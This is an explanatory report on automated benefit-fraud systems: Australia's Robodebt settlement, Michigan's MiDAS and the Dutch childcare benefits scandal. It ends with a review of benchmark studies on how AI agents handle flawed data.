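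That settlement came before the Royal Commission, which made thousands of internal documents public. In September 2024, two class members used the new evidence to seek an appeal against it. They argued that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025, and Beach approved it on June 23, 2026. It is worth up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier one:

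| Purpose | Maximum amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation | $475 million |
| Administration | $60 million |
| Legal costs | $13.5 million |

People who repaid some of an unlawful debt can generally take a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some harm. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness and has no limit on aggravated damages. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death. It pays nothing to people whose debts didn't rely on averaging because they had supplied their own income details after receiving a letter.

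About 125,000 people registered, according to *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young). That is fewer than three in ten of the number who had unlawful debts. If all qualified, compensation would average about $3,500 each after a $35 million commission for Omni Bridgeway, which helped fund the appeal. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported in August that the funder was appealing over its share.

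SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* put the total cost to the government of the scheme, which was meant to save money, at more than $2.4 billion. This is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of it is probably money that the government had no legal basis to demand.

In September 2026, Parliament passed a bill to protect the compensation (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government wanted to stop benefit income tests and compensation-recovery rules from reducing what people receive, and it plans a separate income tax exemption by mid-2027 (Department of Social Services, *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*). Fixed payments are expected from October 2026 to March 2027 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated October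 2026). People who chose an individual assessment will probably wait until at least mid-2028, almost nine years after the government stopped raising debts based only on averaged income.

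## Michigan's MiDAS: treating a discrepancy as intent

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency turned mismatches between records, similar to those that Robodebt turned into debts, into findings of fraud, which requires intent. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a new computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to accuse tens of thousands of people of deliberately lying to get benefits, in many cases because they hadn't answered a questionnaire. The agency later withdrew most of these findings.

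MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old mainframe, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017), which summarizes a report by the state auditor general. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) put the new system's cost at $47 million. The software company FAST Enterprises built it, and the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions advised the agency and managed the project.

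### From a discrepancy to a fraud finding

The fullest description of the process is in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling in a lawsuit that five claimants brought against officials and contractors. The judge, David Lawson, had testimony and case files to work from. He described these steps:

1. MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' and flagged discrepancies. Employees could also open a case, for example when an employer disputed why a job had ended.
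2. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen online communication had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer came in time, the agency's rules required a finding that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled it.
4. If the claimant did answer, certain multiple-choice options also led to a finding of fraud, even when the person indicated that any false information was unintentional.
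5. MiDAS sent notices that ended any current benefits and demanded repayment, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, depending on whether it had reached $500.
6. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, the system added interest and seized tax refunds, and the agency could take money from the person's wages.

MiDAS could not determine whether someone meant to mislead the agency, but its rules automatically treated discrepancies as intentional. The penalty was far heavier than Robodebt's 10 percent. The agency demanded $7,095 in benefits from Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, plus a penalty of $28,380.

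A missing answer is good evidence of fraud only if dishonest people are much more likely than honest ones to ignore the questionnaire. Suppose 10 percent of flagged claimants lied, and 70 percent of the liars and 50 percent of the honest claimants didn't answer. Out of 1,000 flagged claimants, 70 liars and 450 honest claimants didn't answer. About 13 percent of those who didn't answer lied, barely more than the 10 percent among everyone flagged.

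### A questionnaire that didn't state the accusation

The agency's older questionnaire told people that their employer had supplied evidence of an overpayment and that this would lead to a fraud finding. The new one said only that "a question of eligibility and/or qualification" had come up. It warned that if people didn't reply, the agency would decide on the "available information", but it didn't say what that information was or that the agency would treat silence as fraud. In a second ruling, in March 2021, Lawson concluded that claimants could not respond intelligently to an accusation that the form didn't explain.

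CSG had recommended telling claimants about the employer's evidence and the amount at stake, but the agency didn't do this. CSG also recommended removing some answers that led to findings of no fraud, such as one attributing the overpayment to a mistake. It further advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because it seemed too harsh. The agency adopted a form with multiple-choice answers that a computer could easily process.

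The auditor general criticized these communications in April 2016. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported the auditors' conclusion that the agency needed to better explain why it was accusing people. The auditors classed this as a "material condition", their more serious category of problem.

### Wages spread over a quarter

MiDAS also used income spreading, the same basic method as Robodebt's averaging. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but a claimant's eligibility was determined week by week. CSG had recommended dividing quarterly earnings across the weeks when an employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

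In Khadija Cole's case, the agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014, and that it had overpaid her by $362 each week. The overpayments came to $4,706, and the agency added a penalty of $18,824. Identical weekly earnings could come from a salaried job or from dividing a quarterly total by 13, the number of weeks in that period. An AI agent that saw only the weekly figures might take them for payroll records, so it would need to know how the agency had calculated them.

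It is hard to tell from the outcome whether Cole committed fraud. During her bankruptcy, she signed a judgment admitting fraud and a debt of $21,569.83, and the state agreed to accept $7,523.83 as full payment. An innocent person could have had good reason to accept those terms.

### Unread messages and old answers

All five plaintiffs had stopped collecting benefits by the time the agency questioned them, so they had less reason to watch for its messages. The agency also had the wrong address for some of them. It sent Michelle Davison's questionnaire to an address in Flint where she said she no longer lived, and the post office returned a later notice. She gave the agency a new address by phone in December 2014, but it didn't resend the questionnaire, and about two weeks later it issued another fraud finding. She said she first learned of the accusation when the government seized her tax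 refund. She eventually won her appeal.

The evidence about unused online accounts is weaker. Cahoo said she hadn't known about the questionnaire in her account, but someone checked the account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding. She later testified that she had probably seen the documents but might not have read them. Login records also undermined what some of the other plaintiffs said. An agent reviewing such cases could look for logins and returned mail before treating silence as a refusal to answer, although a login doesn't prove that anyone read a particular message.

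Old records also went into MiDAS. Hyon Pak had answered three paper questionnaires in September 2012. More than two years later, an employee typed his handwritten answers into MiDAS, which marked the cases closed within about four hours. The agency issued four fraud findings that day and later reversed them. Lawson still dismissed Pak's claim, because the older forms had explained the accusation and an employee swore that she had decided the cases herself. The agency reused Pak's old answers, but his file doesn't show that the conversion to MiDAS corrupted them.

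### What the agency's reviews found

Employees told the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that MiDAS was attaching fraud to problems such as late filing, which normally raised only questions of overpayment. She turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. The agency then re-examined its cases in several overlapping reviews:

| Cases | Results reported | Number reviewed | Fraud findings not upheld |
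|---|---|---|---|
| Pulled back from appeal hearings | September 2015 | 7,328 | 92% |
| Fully automated, first group | December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, partial results | May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Resolved by computer, final results | August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final results | August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The first row comes from FOX 17 (2015). The second row is the source of the well-known 93 percent figure, which came from the agency's own review. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings and upheld the other 1,462. In 2019, a federal appeals court attributed the figure to the auditor general, but the claimants' lawyers later conceded that they had taken it from news articles and that the state had never produced the audit cited in their complaint.

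That review covered only part of the automated cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, the unemployment agency's parent body, published the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover 62,784 cases in which the person hadn't appealed. The 85 percent is a better estimate for automated decisions because it is based on more of them. If those 40,195 cases include the first 22,427, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the rest.

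Across both groups in the final review, the agency withdrew roughly 44,000 findings, or 70 percent. The review covered cases against 49,910 people, including 4,955 cases already resolved through appeals. The agency refunded more than $20.8 million. Many people got nothing back because they hadn't paid anything, but the agency had taken large sums from others, including $5,983.71 from Kristen Mendyk's tax refunds and wages between 2014 and 2016.

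A reversal meant that the agency no longer considered the case fraud, but the person could still owe money. The Talent Investment Agency said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Mendyk, for example, accepted that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. However, she too later signed a judgment admitting fraud.

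The best breakdown of causes covers only the partial review of cases with staff involvement, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017):

| Reason for reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
| The claimant gave new information | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
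| There was no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeals body had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Converted data isn't on the list, although it could have contributed to cases under other headings. The US Labor Department had told the agency to stop using averaged wages to show that someone worked in a particular week, so reviewers reversed those cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often didn't. Some people who had hidden their wages probably had their cases reversed too, so the reversal rate is not the share of people who were innocent.

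### Did staff involvement help?

The agency reversed 85 percent of the computer's findings and 44 percent of the findings in cases it had referred to an investigator. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that adding a person halved the errors, because the agency hadn't assigned cases to investigators at random. If it referred cases with stronger evidence, more of those findings would have been upheld even if the investigators had added nothing. Reviewers may also have been more reluctant to overturn a colleague than a computer.

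Staff involvement could have helped in some cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) described cases with staff involvement as ones that later included contact with the claimant. Someone who reaches a claimant can learn that a wrong answer was a mistake. But employees could also apply the computer's rules, including the rule that no answer meant fraud. Employees' names appear beside almost every step in Davison's file, and she still got a fraud finding after the agency failed to resend her questionnaire.

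The line between the groups is also unclear. In May 2017, the agency counted roughly 28,000 cases with staff involvement and just over 20,000 fully automated ones. By August, it counted 22,589 with staff involvement and 40,195 fully automated. It didn't explain the change, but it may have reclassified some cases after finding that staff had done little. Employees had opened all three of Mendyk's cases, for example, but the computer decided them, moving each through its final stages within seconds, at night.

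The 44 percent is strong evidence that merely involving staff wasn't enough. An investigator who accepted averaged wages had no more information about a particular week than the computer did. Measuring the value of human judgment would require comparing similar cases, as in experiments on human reviewers.

### Defenses by the state and its contractors

Officials first argued that the system, not they, had made the false findings. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in 2019, observing that "MiDAS did not create itself." Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) summarizes the decision, which let the claim about unfair procedure continue but dismissed claims of unequal treatment and unlawful seizure. At that early stage, the judges had to read the facts in the claimants' favor. The court's account of the system therefore relied on allegations, including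 the 93 percent figure, and is weaker evidence than Lawson's later rulings.

FAST and CSG argued that employees had handled most of the plaintiffs' cases and that the software used no artificial intelligence. Lawson agreed that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" but thought the argument was irrelevant, because the rules required a finding of fraud whether a person or a computer applied them.

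The contractors also said that the agency had made all the decisions, which was partly true. The agency controlled the rules, and CSG had suggested that an examiner review the system's recommended decisions. But the state had relied on CSG for project specifications that called for automatic decisions when a party didn't respond, and CSG had proposed income spreading. FAST had agreed to build letter templates that met legal requirements for delivery. Lawson decided in 2021 that a jury could hold both companies partly responsible, though he considered FAST's argument stronger.

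State officials pointed out that claimants could appeal. Lawson replied that the agency had ended people's benefits and demanded money before any hearing. Officials also said no law had clearly prohibited automated decisions. When the Labor Department objected in September 2015, Moffett-Massey answered that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. That November, the Labor Department formally concluded that the practice violated federal rules. Lawson noted that Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that the agency had ignored him.

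In June 2023, the Sixth Circuit held that the two officials, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, explained that the case had changed since 2019. Lawson had refused to let the plaintiffs represent a larger class, and the four who remained hadn't lost benefits immediately. The procedures they received before losing anything didn't violate clearly established law. The court didn't endorse MiDAS's accuracy, and its immunity decision covered the officials, not the contractors.

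### The Bauserman case and later changes

In a separate case, Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued the agency itself in state court, alleging that it had taken their money without fair notice or a chance to respond. The agency argued that Michigan's constitution gave them no right to claim damages. In July 2022, the state supreme court ruled 4–3 against the agency. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that if the state violates constitutional rights, "it is liable for the harm it causes", according to the Associated Press' *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022).

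The ruling mattered partly because federal courts had been restricting similar claims. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) noted that the US Supreme Court had just all but ended damages claims brought directly under the federal Constitution without authorization from Congress, because it considered them a matter for legislators. In October 2022, Michigan agreed to settle the Bauserman case for $20 million.

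An earlier settlement, in *Zynda v. Arwood*, had committed the agency to suspend collections and review its automated findings. Michigan also passed a law that prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Under that law, an agency could still have an employee apply the same default rule, so the law's effect depends on what evidence the employee must obtain.

MiDAS later had a programming problem that favored people found to have committed fraud. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that state auditors found the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had calculated penalties too low in 49.4 percent of cases and might have missed $840 million. The agency replied in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) that it planned to replace technology it called antiquated.

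States still face pressure to find fraud. In June 2026, the US Labor Department told 53 governors of states and territories to take "immediate action" against it and threatened to withhold administrative funds, according to Purifoy (2026) in *Punching In*. In 2015, the department had told Michigan that every fraud finding required a complete investigation and a chance for the claimant to respond first.

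## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: risk scores and full repayment

The Dutch tax administration sometimes inferred dishonesty from the size of a parent's debt, much as Michigan had inferred it from an unanswered questionnaire. The administration's own rules made these debts very large. Until 2019, it could reclaim a whole year of childcare benefit because of a missing signature. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

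The Dutch tax administration used a discriminatory algorithm, ran mass investigations of childcare providers' clients, and read the law very strictly. The strict reading probably did the most damage, though many accounts focus on the algorithm.

### How the benefit worked

Parents who work or study can get back part of what they pay for registered childcare. The share depends on income. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) put it at up to 96 percent for low-income families and 33.3 percent for high-income ones. Parents pay the rest, called the parental contribution.

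Toeslagen, the tax administration's benefits division, paid benefits in advance and calculated the final amount later, so some repayment was normal. It usually had to pay within eight weeks, before it could check much. According to the Dutch lower house's inquiry report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), until 2011 an inadequate computer system meant Toeslagen could check claims only after payment. Some checks came five years after payment, when parents had long since spent the money on childcare.

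Parents then had to produce contracts, records of hours and proof of payment. Childcare agencies handled much of this, but parents owed the money if the paperwork was wrong. Some providers advertised "free childcare", which the rules didn't allow. In August 2013, officials at the social affairs ministry noted that full repayment was a very harsh penalty for parents who hadn't known that.

### Repaying a year's benefit over a small defect

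Suppose childcare costs a family €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 90 percent. The family receives €10,800 and should pay €1,200 itself, but pays only €700. It could owe very different amounts depending on the rule:

| Rule | Repayment |
|---|---|
| Reclaim the whole year's benefit (practice until 2019) | €10,800 |
| Collect only the unpaid contribution (tax officials' proposal, 2014) | €500 |
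| Recalculate the benefit on the €11,500 actually paid (approach since December 2019) | €450 |

The poorest families faced the largest debts, because a high-income family with the same childcare bill would have received about €4,000 and could not have had to repay more than that.

The law didn't clearly require this all-or-nothing approach. In 2009, Toeslagen asked the government's lawyer whether it could cancel the whole benefit when a parent hadn't paid the contribution. The lawyer advised assessing each case individually and thought the benefit could be reduced proportionally, but said the strict reading could also be argued. Toeslagen chose the strict reading because it regarded these parents as fraudsters, and then sought confirmation in court.

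The Council of State, the highest administrative court, didn't object to the all-or-nothing approach. Frans Weekers, the state secretary responsible for the tax administration, had at first wanted parents in one large case to pay only the missing contribution. He gave in after the court upheld a full repayment in December 2012 and officials told him that the law required it. Toeslagen also demanded full repayment over administrative defects, such as a missing signature. The court abandoned the all-or-nothing approach on October 23, 2019, and the government introduced proportional repayment that December.

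Parliament had left Toeslagen little room for leniency. In 2004, the Council of State, which also advises on bills, had recommended a hardship clause for exceptional cases. The cabinet refused because it wanted the new benefits system to work mechanically, and parliament passed the law without the clause.

The missing signature or unpaid contribution was real, not a data artifact. An AI agent that read every field correctly would still have calculated a debt of €10,800, because the policy required full repayment.

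### What the risk model scored

In 2013, Toeslagen started using a risk classification model to choose applications and changes for staff to check before payment. The Dutch data protection authority investigated it in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020. The model worked as follows:

1. Toeslagen trained it on past applications that staff had classed as correct or incorrect.
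2. Training produced a scorecard that gave points for a few dozen indicators. They included the distance between home and childcare, and whether the applicant was Dutch.
3. Each month, the model gave every application a score from 0 to 1. A higher score meant a closer resemblance to past incorrect applications.
4. The highest-scoring applications went to staff, who could hold back the payment and ask for evidence.

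An employee told the authority that staff received the 100 applications with the highest scores. Toeslagen had said that staff checked, in principle, all applications scoring above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that.

The reviewers couldn't see which indicators had produced a score. A reviewer who knew that the distance to the childcare center looked odd could have checked the address. Without that information, the reviewer would presumably have had to go through the whole file, and the benefit had so many conditions that there were plenty of small defects to find.

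The model estimated the risk that an application was incorrect, which is much broader than fraud. Toeslagen's director said the aim was to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments later. This is a sensible use of a risk score if the mistakes have mild consequences. But Amnesty International considered the model a form of fraud monitoring, because Toeslagen's policy was to use such checks to spot both errors and abuse, and reviewers could label an applicant a fraudster.

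The model may also have learned patterns from past staff decisions, such as classing applications as incorrect over missing signatures or checking foreign applicants more often. The authority's description of the training doesn't show that it did, but retraining on new cases could have reinforced both patterns.

### Nationality as a risk indicator

The tax administration said it had used the nationality indicator since 2013. The authority could confirm its use only from March 2016, because the administration hadn't documented earlier model training. Being non-Dutch raised an applicant's risk score, but not enough to produce a high score on its own. Toeslagen removed the indicator in October 2018, after training showed that it no longer helped predict incorrect applications.

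Nationality has a legitimate role in the benefit rules, because a foreign applicant must live in the Netherlands legally. But the model had no indicator for legal residence, so it gave a foreigner with a valid permit the same nationality points as one without. The authority concluded that Toeslagen could have used less intrusive data and that the nationality indicator was discriminatory.

The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship wasn't the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty was right to reject this, since a model that scores people differently for not being Dutch is using their nationality. The model didn't distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch.

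The nationality field could be perfectly accurate and the result would still be discrimination. Cleaner data wouldn't have solved the problem.

The May 2018 scorecard gave 8 points if the nationality field contained the code 1 or was missing or unknown, and −1 point if it contained 0. The card doesn't define the codes. If more points meant more risk, 1 must have meant non-Dutch and the model treated a blank as a warning sign, but if more points meant less risk, a blank helped the applicant. An agent auditing the model would need the data dictionary to know which.

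### Old nationalities that stayed in the database

Toeslagen's records also contained a true data artifact. Until January 2014, the Dutch population register listed any second nationality held by a Dutch citizen. The register that replaced it lists these people only as Dutch, but Toeslagen's system kept the entries it had already copied. In January 2020, the system still listed a second nationality for 110,000 Dutch citizens, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare benefit.

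The tax administration seems to have misunderstood its own database. In July 2017, it told the authority that it had no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities. Toeslagen's director acknowledged in April 2019 that this was wrong.

The system stored nationalities in two fields, "Nationality 1" and "Nationality 2". An outsider could easily misread these fields because the numbers didn't indicate importance or order, and the first field could be empty while the second was filled.

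The old entries mattered because investigators searched by nationality. In January 2014, the tax administration was investigating false deductions for charitable gifts on 120 to 150 tax returns. The returns came from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian organization in Amsterdam, and the administration suspected that someone was exploiting Ghanaians. Toeslagen then searched for every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality, including as a second nationality, and found 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit.

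In its internal analysis, Toeslagen found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and considered location a more likely explanation. The tax administration said it didn't investigate the applicants further, but the authority couldn't verify this. Amnesty may therefore be overstating what happened when it describes an investigation of all 6,047 people, although the search itself was discriminatory.

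The next month, after investigators noticed that two citizen numbers from an earlier fraud case were active again, Toeslagen searched for all Bulgarians who had recently applied for childcare benefit. It found 363, classed 246 as risky and decided to send them letters as part of a check.

### Investigating all of a provider's clients

The Bulgarian search followed a real fraud that had embarrassed the government. A gang had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The case became public in 2013, and that summer the tax administration set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to pursue people who organized benefit fraud.

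Childcare agencies were among CAF's targets, but Toeslagen often acted against their clients. It stopped benefits for whole groups of parents, sometimes mid-year, before investigating them individually. It then checked their paperwork extremely strictly, and a single missing document could cost a parent several years of benefits. Parents had trouble finding out what was wrong, and appeals were slow.

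Senior officials knew that this would hurt innocent people. In 2015, they noted that they should tell politicians about the "dilemma" of a group approach in which 80 percent of parents were in the wrong and 20 percent were not. The 80 percent figure was an assumption about precision, and the Tweede Kamer inquiry found no numbers to support it. Even if it had been right, an agency with 232 client families would have had about 46 honest ones.

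The best-known case, CAF 11, involved 232 families, according to the title of a 2017 report by the national ombudsman. CAF consulted the tax administration's criminal investigators and prosecutors and concluded that there was no fraud at the childcare provider, but Toeslagen still pursued the parents.

CAF sometimes looked up the risk scores of a provider's clients to supplement a tip, though it didn't choose its targets by score. The scores used nationality as an indicator, which was discriminatory and could make a group of foreign parents look more suspicious.

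Toeslagen had a financial incentive to take this approach. It received €25 million for extra checks on the condition that it save the same amount every year by reducing undue payments. Its managers worked toward that target until 2019. Canceling a year of benefit would help meet the target whether or not the parent had been dishonest.

### How a debt became evidence of intent

Someone who couldn't repay a benefit could ask for a personal payment plan. The tax administration set monthly payments the person could afford. After two years it stopped actively collecting the rest, but it could still deduct money from benefits and tax refunds for another three years.

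It refused such a plan if it thought the debt had arisen through "intent or gross negligence". The person then had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly installments. For the family in the example, that would be €450 a month. A parent who owed €125,000, an amount that the chair of a later inquiry mentioned, would have to pay more than €5,200 a month. If someone fell behind, the tax administration could seize their car or force the sale of their home.

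From 2012 to 2019, the tax administration gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people across its benefits. A common reason was that a parent had reported late that childcare had stopped. When officials later reviewed a sample, they found the label unjustified by current standards in 94 percent of cases. That figure includes cases in which the tax administration hadn't properly recorded or explained its reasons, so it doesn't mean that 94 percent were proven innocent.

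A February 2016 memo proposed applying the label automatically, without any check, to parents who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, in order to get through 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. Amnesty International treated the threshold as established practice, but the inquiry said in December 2020 that it didn't know what had happened to the proposal. Notes to the state secretary in 2019 confirm that Toeslagen did use some threshold amount.

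Under such a rule, a parent who forgot a signature could be labelled a deliberate wrongdoer without anyone examining their intentions. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the missing signature led to a debt of €10,800, which was large enough to trigger the label. The amount mostly reflected the family's childcare costs and low income, so it was very poor evidence of intent.

### The fraud signaling list

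Outside the tax administration, debt counseling services that learned of the intent label could turn people away, and other agencies could also treat those people as fraudsters.

The tax administration also had a separate database, the fraud signaling list (FSV in Dutch), where staff recorded tips and possible signs of tax and benefits fraud. It listed more than 270,000 people when the administration shut it down in early 2020. The data protection authority found that many entries were wrong or out of date and that the administration had kept them too long. Even an entry that started as an unproven tip could lead staff to refuse a payment plan or debt relief years later.

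Staff who refused someone debt relief because of an entry were treating a flag as proof of fraud. The person usually didn't know about the entry and so couldn't contest it.

In April 2022, the authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million over the list. It had already fined the administration €2.75 million in November 2021 for unlawfully using nationality data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021).

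### How much each cause contributed

The parliamentary inquiries didn't determine how much harm the model, the group investigations and the strict reading of the law each caused. The 2020 inquiry couldn't have, because its mandate excluded risk profiles and blacklists. It blamed the group investigations, the all-or-nothing approach and the intent label, and criticized lawmakers and courts as well as the tax administration.

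The House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* summarizes the conclusions of a broader inquiry, which reported in February 2024. The inquiry found that all three branches of government had been "blind" to their unjust treatment of citizens. It also found that the government had violated rights to privacy and equal treatment in using data to fight fraud, and had treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters. It did not estimate how many families each failure had harmed.

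If the model sent staff 100 applications a month, that would be roughly 8,400 from 2013 through 2019, and not all of those applicants would have lost money. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. The model could account for more of them if many applications scored above 0.8, but it clearly wasn't the only cause of ruinous debts. Full repayments also began years before the model was introduced.

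The strict reading of the law, which required full repayment, affected the size of the debts more than the model or the nationality searches did. Under a less strict reading, a parent chosen by the model or caught up in a CAF case would usually have owed a few hundred euros for a small defect. Removing only the model would probably not have helped the parents in CAF 11. The model and the nationality searches matter most for explaining why foreign parents faced extra scrutiny.

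### Compensation and recovery

In December 2020, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021) included the decree for quick flat-rate payments. By June 2021, 19,000 of the 42,000 people who had come forward had received €30,000, or more if their losses were higher. Both figures are early, and the 42,000 includes people whose claims the government hadn't yet accepted, so neither shows how many victims it has recognized as of 2026.

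The flat payment was meant to be fast, but working out larger individual losses was slow. By mid-2021, reviewers were warning that the procedure was nearly unworkable and that some parents would wait years. Amnesty also objected that the scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination.

Money can't repair some of the damage. A government-appointed commission, the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, examined families whose children had been placed in care. Its report, *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), described lasting effects on the children, including damaged relationships with their parents.

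The recovery was still going on in 2026, and the government still had a state secretary for it. That March, a parliamentary committee had to remind ministers of their promise to report every year on the 2024 inquiry's recommendations, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie verzoek VC SZW over voortgangsrapportage aanbevelingen PEFD*. In June, a state commission on discrimination called for an end to profiling citizens and for discrimination assessments across the public sector (NL Times, 2026).

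## How AI agents handle flawed data

Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS or the Dutch risk model, an AI agent that finds an impossible birth date can look for an explanation. Researchers have tested how well agents do this by giving them data with known flaws. They mostly used scientific, business and everyday data, so the results are only a rough guide to how agents would handle benefit records.

### Tables with planted errors

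Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, started with clean tables on subjects such as health and education, and with questions that had one correct answer. They then planted one kind of flaw at a time, in at most 10 percent of the rows, so that a model that ignored the flaw would get the answer wrong. The models could write and run Python code, and the instructions told them to watch for all five kinds of flaw. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the nine models:

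| Table | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 84.9 | 98.1 |
| Missing values | 50.9 | 73.6 | 37.7 |
| Placeholders and obvious errors | 54.7 | 54.7 | 41.5 |
| Outliers | 83.3 | 64.6 | 60.4 |
| Inconsistent formats | 79.2 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Contradictions | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.4 |

OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question about the clean tables correctly but averaged about 62 percent on the flawed ones. Its score fell most, by 59 points, on contradictions such as a journey that ends before it starts. In a benefits file, the equivalent might be a payment dated before the claim.

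With code, o4-mini got 68 percent right when it had to drop flawed rows but only 45 percent when it had to work out the true value from other columns. Gu and colleagues noticed that models often ran a generic routine, such as deleting every row with a blank, without identifying the actual problem. In a fraud audit, an agent that deletes a payroll record because the start date is blank may delete the evidence that a claimant lives and works in the country.

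AI models can fail to handle flawed data correctly even when told exactly which entries are wrong. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave three models different versions of 154 RADAR tables. Marking every relevant error made little difference to accuracy. When the models used code, they scored 39 to 59 points higher on repaired tables than on marked ones.

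The order of the rows also affected the results, although the correct answers did not depend on it. When GPT-5 mini read the tables without code, it found all the relevant errors 61 percent of the time if they were near the bottom and 44 percent if they were near the top. An agent that reads records this way could reach different conclusions depending on how the agency sorted the file. All three models were mid-tier, and stronger models may be less sensitive to order.

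### Errors that only show up across many rows

A wrong value can look normal on its own. In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (March 2025), Bendinelli, Dox and Holz asked GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to clean three datasets that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. They scored the agents by how much a prediction model improved when trained on the cleaned data.

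The agents often caught single illogical entries but missed errors that affected a whole group. In a file of 100,000 hotel bookings, the researchers had added 10 to the time between booking and arrival for every booking in 2016. Comparing 2016 with other years would have exposed the error, but no model detected it. The researchers had also blanked out the country for most Portuguese guests in 2016 and 2017. Nearly every run that filled these blanks used "Other", although Portugal was by far the most likely answer based on the 2015 records.

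Conversion errors and reused codes in old government databases affect whole groups of records. An agent that checks one record at a time could report a large group of similar frauds, even though their similarity suggests a common technical cause.

The hotel data was hard for people too. Two data scientists, given an hour for each dataset, failed to improve the score on it. With ten times its original text allowance, Gemini 2.0 Flash improved the hotel score by 1.9 percent and beat the data scientists on a dataset of Titanic passengers, 8.9 percent to 6.2 percent. However, it could submit many versions and keep the one with the best score. An agent auditing benefits gets no such score, because nobody knows in advance which claimants are honest.

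AI agents can also misread tables that have layout errors. In *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026) damaged tables in ways that a person could still repair, then asked models 506 questions about them. Claude Opus 4.6, reading the tables as text and using code, scored 88 percent on the originals and 79 percent on the damaged versions. GPT-5.4 fell from 84 to 65 percent. The hardest damage to repair was a column that had slipped down relative to the others, on which the best setup scored 57 percent. In a benefits file, that error could put one person's date of death beside another person's name.

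### Stale, empty and contradictory results

Agents often have to look things up in other systems, which can return bad information without an error message. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) ran agents on 120 short tasks and tampered with one result in each. They tested DeepSeek, Llama, GPT-4.1 mini and two setups of Gemini. The agents passed 92 percent of the tasks in which a tool openly failed, for example by timing out, and 92 percent of those involving a security attack, but only 48 percent of those in which the tool returned data that was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty.

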